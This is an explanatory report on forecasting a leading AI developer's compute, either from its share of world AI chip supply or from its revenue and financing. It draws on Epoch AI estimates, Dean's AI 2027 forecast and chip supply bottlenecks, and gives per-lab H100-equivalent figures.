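# Forecasting a leading AI developer's compute: share of world chip supply versus revenue and financing

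## The two methods and the quantities they forecast

An AI developer's compute is the computing power it can use to build and run its models. It comes from AI chips, which perform many simple calculations in parallel and are installed in data centers by the hundred thousand. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could use computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly four times what it had a year earlier. The estimate is from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI chips, models and companies.

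Forecasters project a leading AI developer's compute in two ways. The top-down method starts from all the AI chips in the world and assigns the developer a share. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, used this method to forecast the chips in AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The bottom-up method adds the developer's revenue to what it can raise from investors and lenders, then divides the total by the price of compute.

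### What developers use compute for

A developer needs compute for research, for training and for serving customers. Research comes before the final training run and, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, includes experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that the company never releases. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Serving customers, or inference, means running that model each time somebody sends it a question or a task.

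How much compute goes to each use is uncertain. Dean guessed that in 2024 OpenAI used 40% of its compute on training runs, 33% on serving customers, 20% on synthetic data and 4% on research experiments, and expected the customers' share to fall to 30% in 2025. That share seems to have risen instead. From reported figures, Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and all research and development. Epoch AI also attributes most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute to experiments, whereas Dean attributes more to training runs. Part of this disagreement may come from different labels, since Dean counts OpenAI's attempts at a next-generation model as training. A developer can move chips from one use to another, so both methods forecast the total first and leave its division among uses for later.

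### Why the total matters

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from automating all programming work to superintelligence over the course of 2027, a period forecasters call the takeoff. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), by the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. A back-of-envelope calculation shows where these dates come from. January and December 2027 are 21 and 32 months after the scenario's publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 49 months, or December 2027 and May 2029.

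The group then corrected these dates because it expected compute and the human workforce to grow more slowly in the coming years. It used its AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress from compute and labor. It first set the model's parameters so that the takeoff fell on the dates above if growth in these inputs did not slow. Adding the slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, roughly half a year later at the start of the range and a year later at the end.

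An earlier comparison gave an effect of similar size. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the central date for a "superhuman coder" about five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did, and about one of those years came from lower projections of compute and labor at the leading developer. Neither result separates the effect of compute from that of labor. Both results also come from the same model, so the earlier one does little to confirm the later one.

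The February dates show what the measured pace implies, but the forecasters expected a later start. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation, where the takeoff begins, was then 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Later updates pointed to faster progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that real progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Slower compute growth presumably has less effect on so early a date, because it has one year to add up rather than three. It is also unclear how much of a slowdown to assume. The August model still used projections of compute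 and labor from December 2025, and Halstead by then expected more spending on chips and data centers than those projections allowed for.

### Stock and budget, owner and user

A compute stock is the chips a developer can use, or that exist worldwide, at one moment. A compute budget is the money a developer spends on compute in a year. Confusing the two causes a large error for a fast-growing company, because a year's spending pays for the average amount of compute in use during the year, and the stock on December 31 is well above that average.

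Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides an example of how to convert spending into compute. It reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) fits a growth curve to the two totals and estimates that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's central price estimate is $1.95 per hour for compute equivalent to one H100. A year has 8,760 hours, so that rate of spending pays for the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s. Using the 2024 total instead would give about 146,000 (a rough calculation, not Epoch AI's), which is too low by almost a third.

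Both methods forecast the compute a developer uses, whoever owns the chips. The owner and the user are often different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a large owner does not necessarily have a large AI lab. Google then owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, but some were not yet running, and it rented others to customers or used them for its other products. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, is 1.6 million, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

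Even the user of a chip is sometimes debatable. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI probably cannot redirect to research. Anthropic has similar arrangements with its cloud partners, except that Anthropic pays for the chips and books all of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, so it excludes the Microsoft chips from OpenAI's total but includes the comparable chips in Anthropic's. It estimates that this choice can change a developer's total by around 10% to 25%.

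### H100-equivalents, gigawatts and dollars

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make 2.3 million H100e. Dean uses total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by eight gives its score of about 15,800, so both definitions use the same H100 speed as their reference.

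H100e measures a chip's rated calculating speed. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip fetches data from memory than on how fast it calculates, so two fleets with the same H100e may serve quite different numbers of customers.

OpenAI discloses its capacity in gigawatts, which measure the electrical power of its data centers. To convert these to H100e, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, after a delay for installation. The mix matters because, on Epoch AI's figures for power and speed, one megawatt of H100s is equivalent to about 690 H100e and one megawatt of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to about 1,200. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatts most likely cover computing equipment only, which would mean OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If they also cover cooling and other building loads, it had just over 1 million.

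The third measure, dollars, describes a budget, while the other two describe a stock. The table gives all three for OpenAI, using Epoch AI's figures, along with growth rates calculated from those figures.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on cloud compute during the year | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4× |
| Power capacity at the end of the year | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2× |
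| Compute stock at the end of the year | 386,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 4.5× |

Compute grows fastest when measured in H100e, mainly because newer chips do more calculations per watt and per dollar. Comparing a year's total with a year-end stock also adds to the gap between growth rates. The claim that "OpenAI's compute is tripling every year" can therefore be true in gigawatts but wrong in H100e and dollars.

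Spending also offers a check on the estimate from power. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates 1.64 million H100e from spending and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, it estimates 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. The ranges around the two 2024 estimates overlap, but the one from spending is about a third higher, so even a past year's compute is known only approximately.

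### The two formulas

Earlier models of AI takeoff started from the whole economy rather than an individual company's accounts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" and Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model set AI spending as a share of economic output and let that share rise over time. This is reasonable for forecasting decades ahead, but it cannot be used to estimate how many chips one developer will have in two years.

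The top-down method answers that question with one multiplication:

**C = S × s**

C is the developer's compute stock in H100e on a given date, S is the world's stock on the same date, and s is the developer's compute share, the fraction of S that it uses. If the world has 16 million H100e in operation and the developer uses 10% of them, C is 1.6 million H100e.

These round numbers are close to OpenAI's position at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running chips. S and s have to refer to the same pool of chips. Applying a 10% share of running chips to all chips sold would give 2 million H100e instead of 1.6 million.

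Dean forecasts that the world's stock of compute will grow 2.25 times a year and the leading developer's share 1.5 times a year. Multiplying these rates gives growth of about 3.4 times a year in the developer's compute through 2027. Dean then calculates what this compute would cost, allowing for chips getting cheaper, but does not use the cost to limit the forecast. Dean projects revenue separately.

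In the bottom-up method the money comes first:

**C = (r × R + F) / p**

R is the developer's revenue in dollars per year, and r is the share of that revenue it spends on compute. F is the outside finance, from investors and lenders, that it spends on compute in the same year. The compute budget is therefore r × R + F. The price per H100e-year, p, is what the developer pays to use one H100e for a year. Dividing dollars per year by dollars per H100e-year gives H100e, the same unit as in the top-down formula. If R and F are totals for a calendar year, C is the average compute in use during that year. For C to be the stock at the end of the year, R and F must be annualized rates at that point, as in the Anthropic example.

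Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, about what OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025 according to the AI Futures Project. If it spends half of this on compute and adds $10 billion of outside money, its compute budget is $20 billion. At $12,500 per H100e-year, or about $1.43 an hour, that pays for 1.6 million H100e. The even split between revenue and outside finance is illustrative, and the inputs were chosen so that both formulas give the same answer.

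Errors affect the two formulas differently. In the top-down formula, an S or s that is 20% too high makes C 20% too high. In the bottom-up example, revenue that is 20% too high adds $2 billion to a $20 billion budget, so C comes out 10% too high, because outside finance supplies the other half. An error in the price affects the whole budget. If p turns out to be $10,000, the $20 billion buys 2 million H100e.

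The top-down formula also leaves out the developer's ability to pay for its share, and the bottom-up formula does not account for whether enough chips exist. Setting the two equal gives s = (r × R + F) / (p × S). In the example, renting all the world's 16 million H100e at $12,500 each would cost $200 billion a year, and the developer's $20 billion is 10% of that. If everyone pays the same price, a forecast that doubles the developer's share of compute also doubles its share of the world's total compute bill.

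## How the world's stock of AI chips is projected

Dean forecasts that the world's compute stock will grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. This rate assumes that chips become 1.35 times more efficient each year and that factories make 1.65 times as many. Together, these give about ninefold growth over two and three-quarter years. Dean gets to tenfold partly by assuming that AI developers will use AI to design more efficient chips in 2027.

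### Chip efficiency

Dean measures efficiency as calculating speed per unit of silicon area, because a chip can be faster just by being bigger, and bigger chips use up more of a factory's capacity. The H100 performs about 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, and Dean expects 6 quadrillion from the R200, a chip in Nvidia's Rubin generation. But the R200 would also have about 2.4 times the area, so its speed per unit of area would be only 2.5 times that of the H100. Over three years, that is growth of 1.35 times a year, the same as the historical trend Epoch AI measured.

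Dean assumes that the average AI chip improves as fast as Nvidia's best ones. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI compute, and rival chips such as Google's TPUs depend on the same advances at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all advanced chips.

### The three production limits

Making an AI chip takes three scarce inputs. The first is space on advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC prints the processors. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the processor with data quickly. The third is advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, which joins the processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The scarcest of these inputs limits the number of finished chips.

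Dean expected wafers to be plentiful through 2027. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced process families, N5 and N3, and their production lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. Dean calculated that AI chips would need no more than about 40% of this capacity by 2027, even if their production doubled every year. Phones and PCs used much of the rest, so AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers.

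Packaging and HBM had no such reserve. AI chips already used most of the supply, so production could grow only as fast as TSMC and the memory makers added capacity. The supply of both inputs grew by a factor of about 2.5 in 2024. For the following years, TSMC planned to expand packaging by a factor of 1.6 a year, and SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, projected that HBM demand would grow at the same rate.

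Dean expected both to beat these plans and double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because the products were getting harder to make. Packaging was moving toward stacking chips, which lowers the share that work, and memory stacks were going from 8 layers to 12 and 16. Two divided by 1.2 is 1.67, which Dean rounds to 1.65. This is close to the companies' own 1.6, but the doubling and the reduction are Dean's judgments.

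Dean's year-by-year forecast looks like this:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Silicon area produced, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Compute produced during the year, H100e | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World compute stock at the end of the year, H100e | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

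The third row is the product of the first two. In 2027, for example, 25 million H100-sized chips at 2.4 times the H100's efficiency make 60 million H100e, which is 60% of the final stock. The total is therefore sensitive to the forecast for that year. Dean expected a shortage of wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. If that slowdown came in 2027 instead, the year's output would be 48 million H100e and the stock would end at 88 million (a rough calculation, not Dean's).

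### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers from financial reports, company statements and analysts' figures.

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the revenue from AI computing hardware that Nvidia reports each quarter. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to divide this revenue among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip. The prices are uncertain. For the GB200, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimated number of chips is about 9% too low.

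Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. For comparison, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so using Huang's figures would raise the world total by roughly 0.8 million H100e, or about 5% of what companies had sold by then.

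The other designers' chip volumes are harder to estimate. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI divides Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by an estimated price, calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of its 90% ranges for individual chips extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The range for the world total is probably narrower, because errors for different chips partly cancel out.

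The count leaves out chips from smaller designers, which makes it too low. It also still includes retired chips, which raises it, but Epoch AI expects this effect to be small because most of the stock is so new.

### The forecast against sales in 2025

Dean forecast 18 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then, some of them not yet running. The figures are close given the uncertainty in the count, but this is partly because Dean's starting stock was too high and the growth rate too low, and these errors offset each other.

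Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies a stock of about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024 (Dean has 8.5 million) and sales of about 13 million in 2025 (Dean has 11 million). The difference in the 2024 stock dates from 2023 or earlier. Dean puts the stock at 4 million at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million. Some of that gap arises because Epoch AI's figures omit Nvidia chips from before 2022 and Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips from before 2024. Their estimates of Nvidia's 2023 sales are close, at 1.2 million for Dean and 1.1 million for Epoch AI.

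The low growth rate seems to come from the division by 1.2 for manufacturing difficulty, which looks like the weakest of Dean's inputs. The doubling of packaging and memory was about right for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9 times, from between 35,000 and 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to between 65,000 and 75,000 a year later. The HBM market also grew 1.9 times, from $18 billion to $35 billion. But Epoch AI found that the compute added in 2025 was 2.7 times what was added in 2024, which is exactly what Dean's factors give without the division by 1.2 (2 × 1.35). This evidence covers only one year, and the memory figures reflect prices as well as quantities.

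### Wafers became scarce early

Dean correctly predicted which inputs would limit production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that year but only about 12% of advanced wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the main one as TSMC expanded its packaging lines.

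Wafer supply then tightened, well before Dean's date. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published in March by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, called wafers the dominant bottleneck and found that the packaging shortage was easing. It estimated that AI would take just under 60% of wafers made on N3, the newer of the two process families, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use N3. On an earnings call quoted by Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he had asked the cloud companies about power supplies for their data centers, and they had replied that the bottleneck was silicon from TSMC.

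Dean's estimate of 40% covers N5 and N3 together, so these percentages contradict it less directly than they seem to. On Epoch AI's figures, N3 made up about 41% of the combined supply at the end of 2025. If that proportion held, 86% of N3 would be about 35% of the combined supply, before counting AI chips still made on N5. Dean's total may therefore turn out to be roughly right, but Dean did not anticipate that nearly all AI chip designers would move to the same process at about the same time. This creates a shortage on that process even while other lines have customers that AI chips could displace.

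TSMC cannot quickly make more N3 wafers because it first has to build more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the equipment. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years. Until then, extra wafers for AI have to come from other customers, mainly phone makers. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 1.5 million more of Google's TPUv7 chips. That is roughly 3.5 million H100e, which is useful but small compared with the 13 million sold in 2025, and smaller still compared with sales in 2026.

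Those chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. The memory shortage has raised the price of ordinary memory so much that HBM is no longer clearly more profitable to make. Chiam and colleagues therefore thought that chip buyers would have to pay more before memory makers switched more capacity to HBM. Epoch AI reported in May that the shortage was expected to last through 2027.

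### The case for tripling

Some forecasters expect supply to grow faster than Dean did. In a 2026 post on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host, Dwarkesh Patel, assumes that AI compute triples every year and divides this growth into three factors:

- Better chips contribute 1.4 times.
- New factories contribute 1.2 times.
- Wafers that AI takes from phones and other devices contribute 1.8 times.

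Multiplied together, these factors give 3.0. Patel's figure for better chips is close to Dean's 1.35, so the two disagree almost entirely about production. Patel's production factors multiply to 2.2, compared with Dean's 1.65.

The factor of 1.8 cannot last, as Patel points out, because AI's share of wafers cannot exceed 100%. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI's share of N3 wafers will rise from 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, a factor of only 1.4. If Patel's other two factors stayed the same, growth in 2027 would be about 2.4 times instead of three. Once AI used all the N3 wafers, better chips and new factories alone would give growth of about 1.7 times a year. The limit could be somewhat looser, because AI chips will later move to N2, TSMC's next process, where they can again displace other customers.

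Epoch AI's measurements for 2026 also point to growth of less than three times a year. It found in October that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Its earlier trend of 3.3 times a year for total capacity went back to 2022, so it included that surge. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Rubin, since Nvidia had not yet booked any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. A new chip generation can change supply quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, mostly because it shipped more chips, but also because they were more powerful.

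The table shows what these growth rates imply for the world's stock of chips sold. The first row gives Dean's forecast. The other figures are rough calculations that start from Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, including 13.3 million sold that year.

| Assumption | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast from April 2025 | 40M | 100M |
| Stock grows 2.25 times a year | 45M | 101M |
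| Yearly sales grow 2.5 times | 53M | 137M |
| Yearly sales triple in 2026, then grow 2.4 times in 2027 | 60M | 156M |
| Yearly sales triple in both years | 60M | 180M |

Continued tripling would therefore produce 80% more compute than Dean forecast for the end of 2027. Sales so far suggest a stock between those two figures. In November, Epoch AI reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. This fits the row with sales growth of 2.5 times, where the stock grows about 2.7 times in 2026, from 20 million to 53 million. If 2026 does end near 53 million, sales would need to grow only 1.4 times in 2027 to reach Dean's 100 million, a much sharper slowdown than the wafer estimates imply. A stock of about 130 to 140 million H100e at the end of 2027 looks more likely, although an error in the 20 million starting point would carry through to this estimate.

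### Forecasts beyond 2027

The forecasts slow further after 2027. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that the world's AI data centers would reach 435 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, revised the project's figures in its own *Compute Forecast* and expects about 370 GW by 2031. An earlier draft cites a newer AI Futures Project forecast of 300 GW by 2030, about 30% less than the original.

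Europe 2031 assumes that growth in electrical power, once 3.4 times a year and now about 2.2 times, will fall to 1.25 times by 2031. Power grows more slowly than compute because the power needed per H100e is falling, from 750 watts in 2025 to 550 watts in 2027 in Dean's forecast. At that pace, power growth of 2.2 times a year would mean compute growth of about 2.6 times, close to what Epoch AI measured.

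The revision lowers the growth rate but not the starting point. Europe 2031 begins with about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice the 15 GW that Dean forecast for the end of 2025. The two figures may differ partly because they cover different amounts of equipment. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power requirement of Epoch AI's first world total, published in January 2026, at over 10 GW. Epoch AI bases such figures on the chips alone and estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice as much.

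The main reason for the expected slowdown is the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced wafers and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that these machines will be the biggest constraint on AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031 builds on an estimate by Dylan Patel and assumes that about 700 of them will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onward, their total output would be enough for 780 to 870 GW.

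Growing from 30 GW to about 370 GW would take roughly two-fifths of that output. The supply of EUV machines therefore does not rule out the forecast, but phones, PCs and other devices also need chips made on these machines, and memory or packaging could run short first.

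## How one developer's share is assigned

The top-down method also requires an estimate of the developer's share of the world's AI compute. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about 5% at the end of 2024 and expects the leading developer to use 15% to 20% by the end of 2027, so the share grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. This adds less growth than supply, which grows by a factor of 2.25 a year, but there is much less evidence for the share estimate.

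### Owners and users

Dean divides the world's chips twice, first among the companies that own them and then among those that use them. The owners are mostly cloud and technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The users include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the teams inside Google and Meta that develop advanced models. Each list also has entries for China and for everyone else.

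Dean estimates the owners' chips for 2024 from a report on that year's production and purchases, and for 2025 from the spending companies had announced. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion of AI investment for 2025. Dean assumes that 70% of this would go to AI servers, up from 55% the year before. At $23,000 per H100e, that $56 billion would buy about 2.4 million H100e.

Companies had not announced such plans for 2027, so Dean relies on judgments about demand and investors. Microsoft's ownership share rises from 13% to 18% because of its relationship with OpenAI. Meta's share falls from 12% to 9% because its mostly open models earn too little to justify the same spending. xAI's share rises from 2% to 9%, partly because Elon Musk backs it.

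The list of users also starts from spending. OpenAI reportedly expected a computing bill of $5.4 billion for 2024, and Dean estimates that it rented an average of 250,000 H100s that year and 460,000 by the end. The implied price is about $21,600 per H100 per year, or $2.47 an hour. Dividing 460,000 by Dean's figure of 8.5 million for the world stock gives the starting share of about 5%, so the first number in the top-down series is a bottom-up estimate.

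For 2027, Dean assumes that OpenAI stays in the lead and assigns it a 20% share. Shares must add up to 100%, so other users lose what the leading developers gain. In Dean's forecast, US users outside the large developers fall from 23% to 11%, and users in the rest of the world fall from 18% to 11%. Dean also forecasts that Google will move chips away from its other products, raising the share of its compute used to develop advanced AI from 30% in 2024 to 90%.

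That last figure looks too high. According to Epoch AI, Google expects just over half of its machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026, and some of that serves outside customers such as Anthropic. If Google keeps renting out chips on this scale, other developers might get more compute than Dean assumes.

Dean calls both the supply forecast and the distribution forecast "uncertain but informed", but the supply forecast has more evidence behind it. Dean could compare it with TSMC's expansion plans and SK Hynix's demand projections, whereas no comparable data exist on how developers will divide the chips in 2027. The distribution forecast also contains small inconsistencies, as one would expect from rough judgments. For example, it has xAI owning 9% of the world's compute in 2027 but using 12%, even though Dean assumes xAI uses only the chips it owns.

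### Where revenue enters

Dean projects revenue separately from compute, but some of the reasoning about shares depends on revenue. Dean puts Anthropic slightly behind OpenAI in 2024 because Anthropic had less revenue and fewer users, and therefore less access to capital. Dean also expects the leading developer to start building its own data centers in late 2026 and 2027, which would fit with run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $50 billion by the end of 2026. The developer would then spend about $90 billion to acquire 6% of the world's compute, or 6 million H100e at $15,000 each, and rent the rest.

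This part of the forecast has held up fairly well. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was over $40 billion by late August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's was reportedly close to $45 billion in May. OpenAI has also designed its own chip, Jalapeño, and published the first performance measurements in August, according to *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026).

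But the $50 billion is used to argue for the 20% share, not to calculate it. If revenue had reached only $25 billion, the share would have stayed at 20% unless a forecaster noticed the problem and chose a new share by hand.

### Estimates for five developers

More evidence on shares is available now than when Dean wrote. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for the five US developers that it believes have the most compute. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The growth rates are calculated from the estimates.

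| Compute used, H100e | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39M | 1.74M | 1.25M–2.19M | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42M | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 0.21M | 1.19M | 0.84M–1.72M | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25M | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20M | 0.62M | 0.55M–0.70M | 3.0× |

Epoch AI gets the ranges by running each calculation many times with different plausible inputs and leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that some of the input ranges involve guesswork.

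Dean gave the leader 9% of the world's compute between July 2025 and February 2026, which is close to these estimates. Nine percent of the 18 million H100e that Dean forecast for the end of 2025 is 1.6 million, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI. The growth rate also matches Epoch AI's figures, which show OpenAI's compute growing 4.5 times in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI's share therefore grew 1.5 times, from about 5.8% of all chips sold to 8.7%.

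This is only one year of data for one company. Dean's forecast is for whichever developer leads, and by Epoch AI's central estimates that was DeepMind at the end of 2024 and OpenAI a year later. Measured that way, the leader's share grew about 1.4 times. But the 2024 estimate for DeepMind ranges from 0.21 to 0.78 million, so OpenAI may well have led in both years. Anthropic's share grew faster than either, by about 1.9 times, so a forecast based on OpenAI alone could miss a change of leader.

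### From gigawatts to chips

The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmer ones because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which roughly tripled each year from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025 to H100e in three steps:

1. **Adjust the power figure.** OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that the figure covers only computing equipment, and in the remaining cases divides it by between 1.1 and 1.7. After a further small allowance for errors in OpenAI's own total, the central estimate is 1,950 megawatts.
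2. **Choose the chips.** OpenAI mostly rents under long contracts, so older chips stay in its fleet as it adds new ones. Epoch AI fills each year's added capacity with the mix of chips that Nvidia had sold about three months earlier. If installation takes longer, fewer of the chips added in 2025 are from the newer and more efficient Blackwell generation.
3. **Divide by the power per chip.** An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its part of the server and networking equipment. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, needs about 2,090 watts but is equivalent to 2.53 H100s.

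A simplified version of the calculation uses 1.48 H100s for every GB200, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the mix at the end of 2025 without the oldest chips. Together, 1.48 H100s and one GB200 draw about 4,240 watts and provide 4.01 H100e, or 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would be about 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model also includes A100s, an older chip that provides less compute per watt, and gives 1.74 million H100e.

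The power figure for Anthropic is weaker because it comes from a competitor. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 980. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the compute estimate by only 15%.

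A bigger problem is that the memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or its chips may be cheaper. Epoch AI's count of chips in individual data centers supports the memo's higher share. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana campus, which Anthropic probably uses alone, had about 470,000 H100e, and that Anthropic likely uses about 200,000 more in Mississippi. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible.

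SpaceXAI is the easiest case. Most of its compute was at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and SpaceX has published chip counts for them.

### Labs inside larger companies

Google and Meta own most of the compute their labs use, but neither publishes how much the labs get. Epoch AI starts with about 5 million H100e owned by Google at the end of 2025 and estimates that 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half. Averaging the two gives DeepMind 46% of the running compute, or just under 1.6 million H100e.

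The division is difficult because DeepMind's work appears in both halves. The cloud business rents chips to other companies but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The internal half includes DeepMind's research and consumer chatbot, along with advertising, search, maps and many other products.

Google's accounts provide a partial check. The company reported $16.8 billion of central costs in 2025, mostly for shared AI research and development, compared with $19 billion of research and development costs at OpenAI. DeepMind pays less for compute because it mainly uses Google's own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI therefore thinks DeepMind may have used around 1 million H100e for research and development, not counting compute used to serve customers. But the cost figures also include salaries and data, so they are weak evidence of compute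 use.

Meta's other large use of compute is recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI assigns about half of these to Meta's AI lab, plus a small amount of rented compute. It calls its range of 33% to 80% for the lab's portion of Meta's own chips "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's investment would go to its core business, but it then spent heavily on hiring AI researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute".

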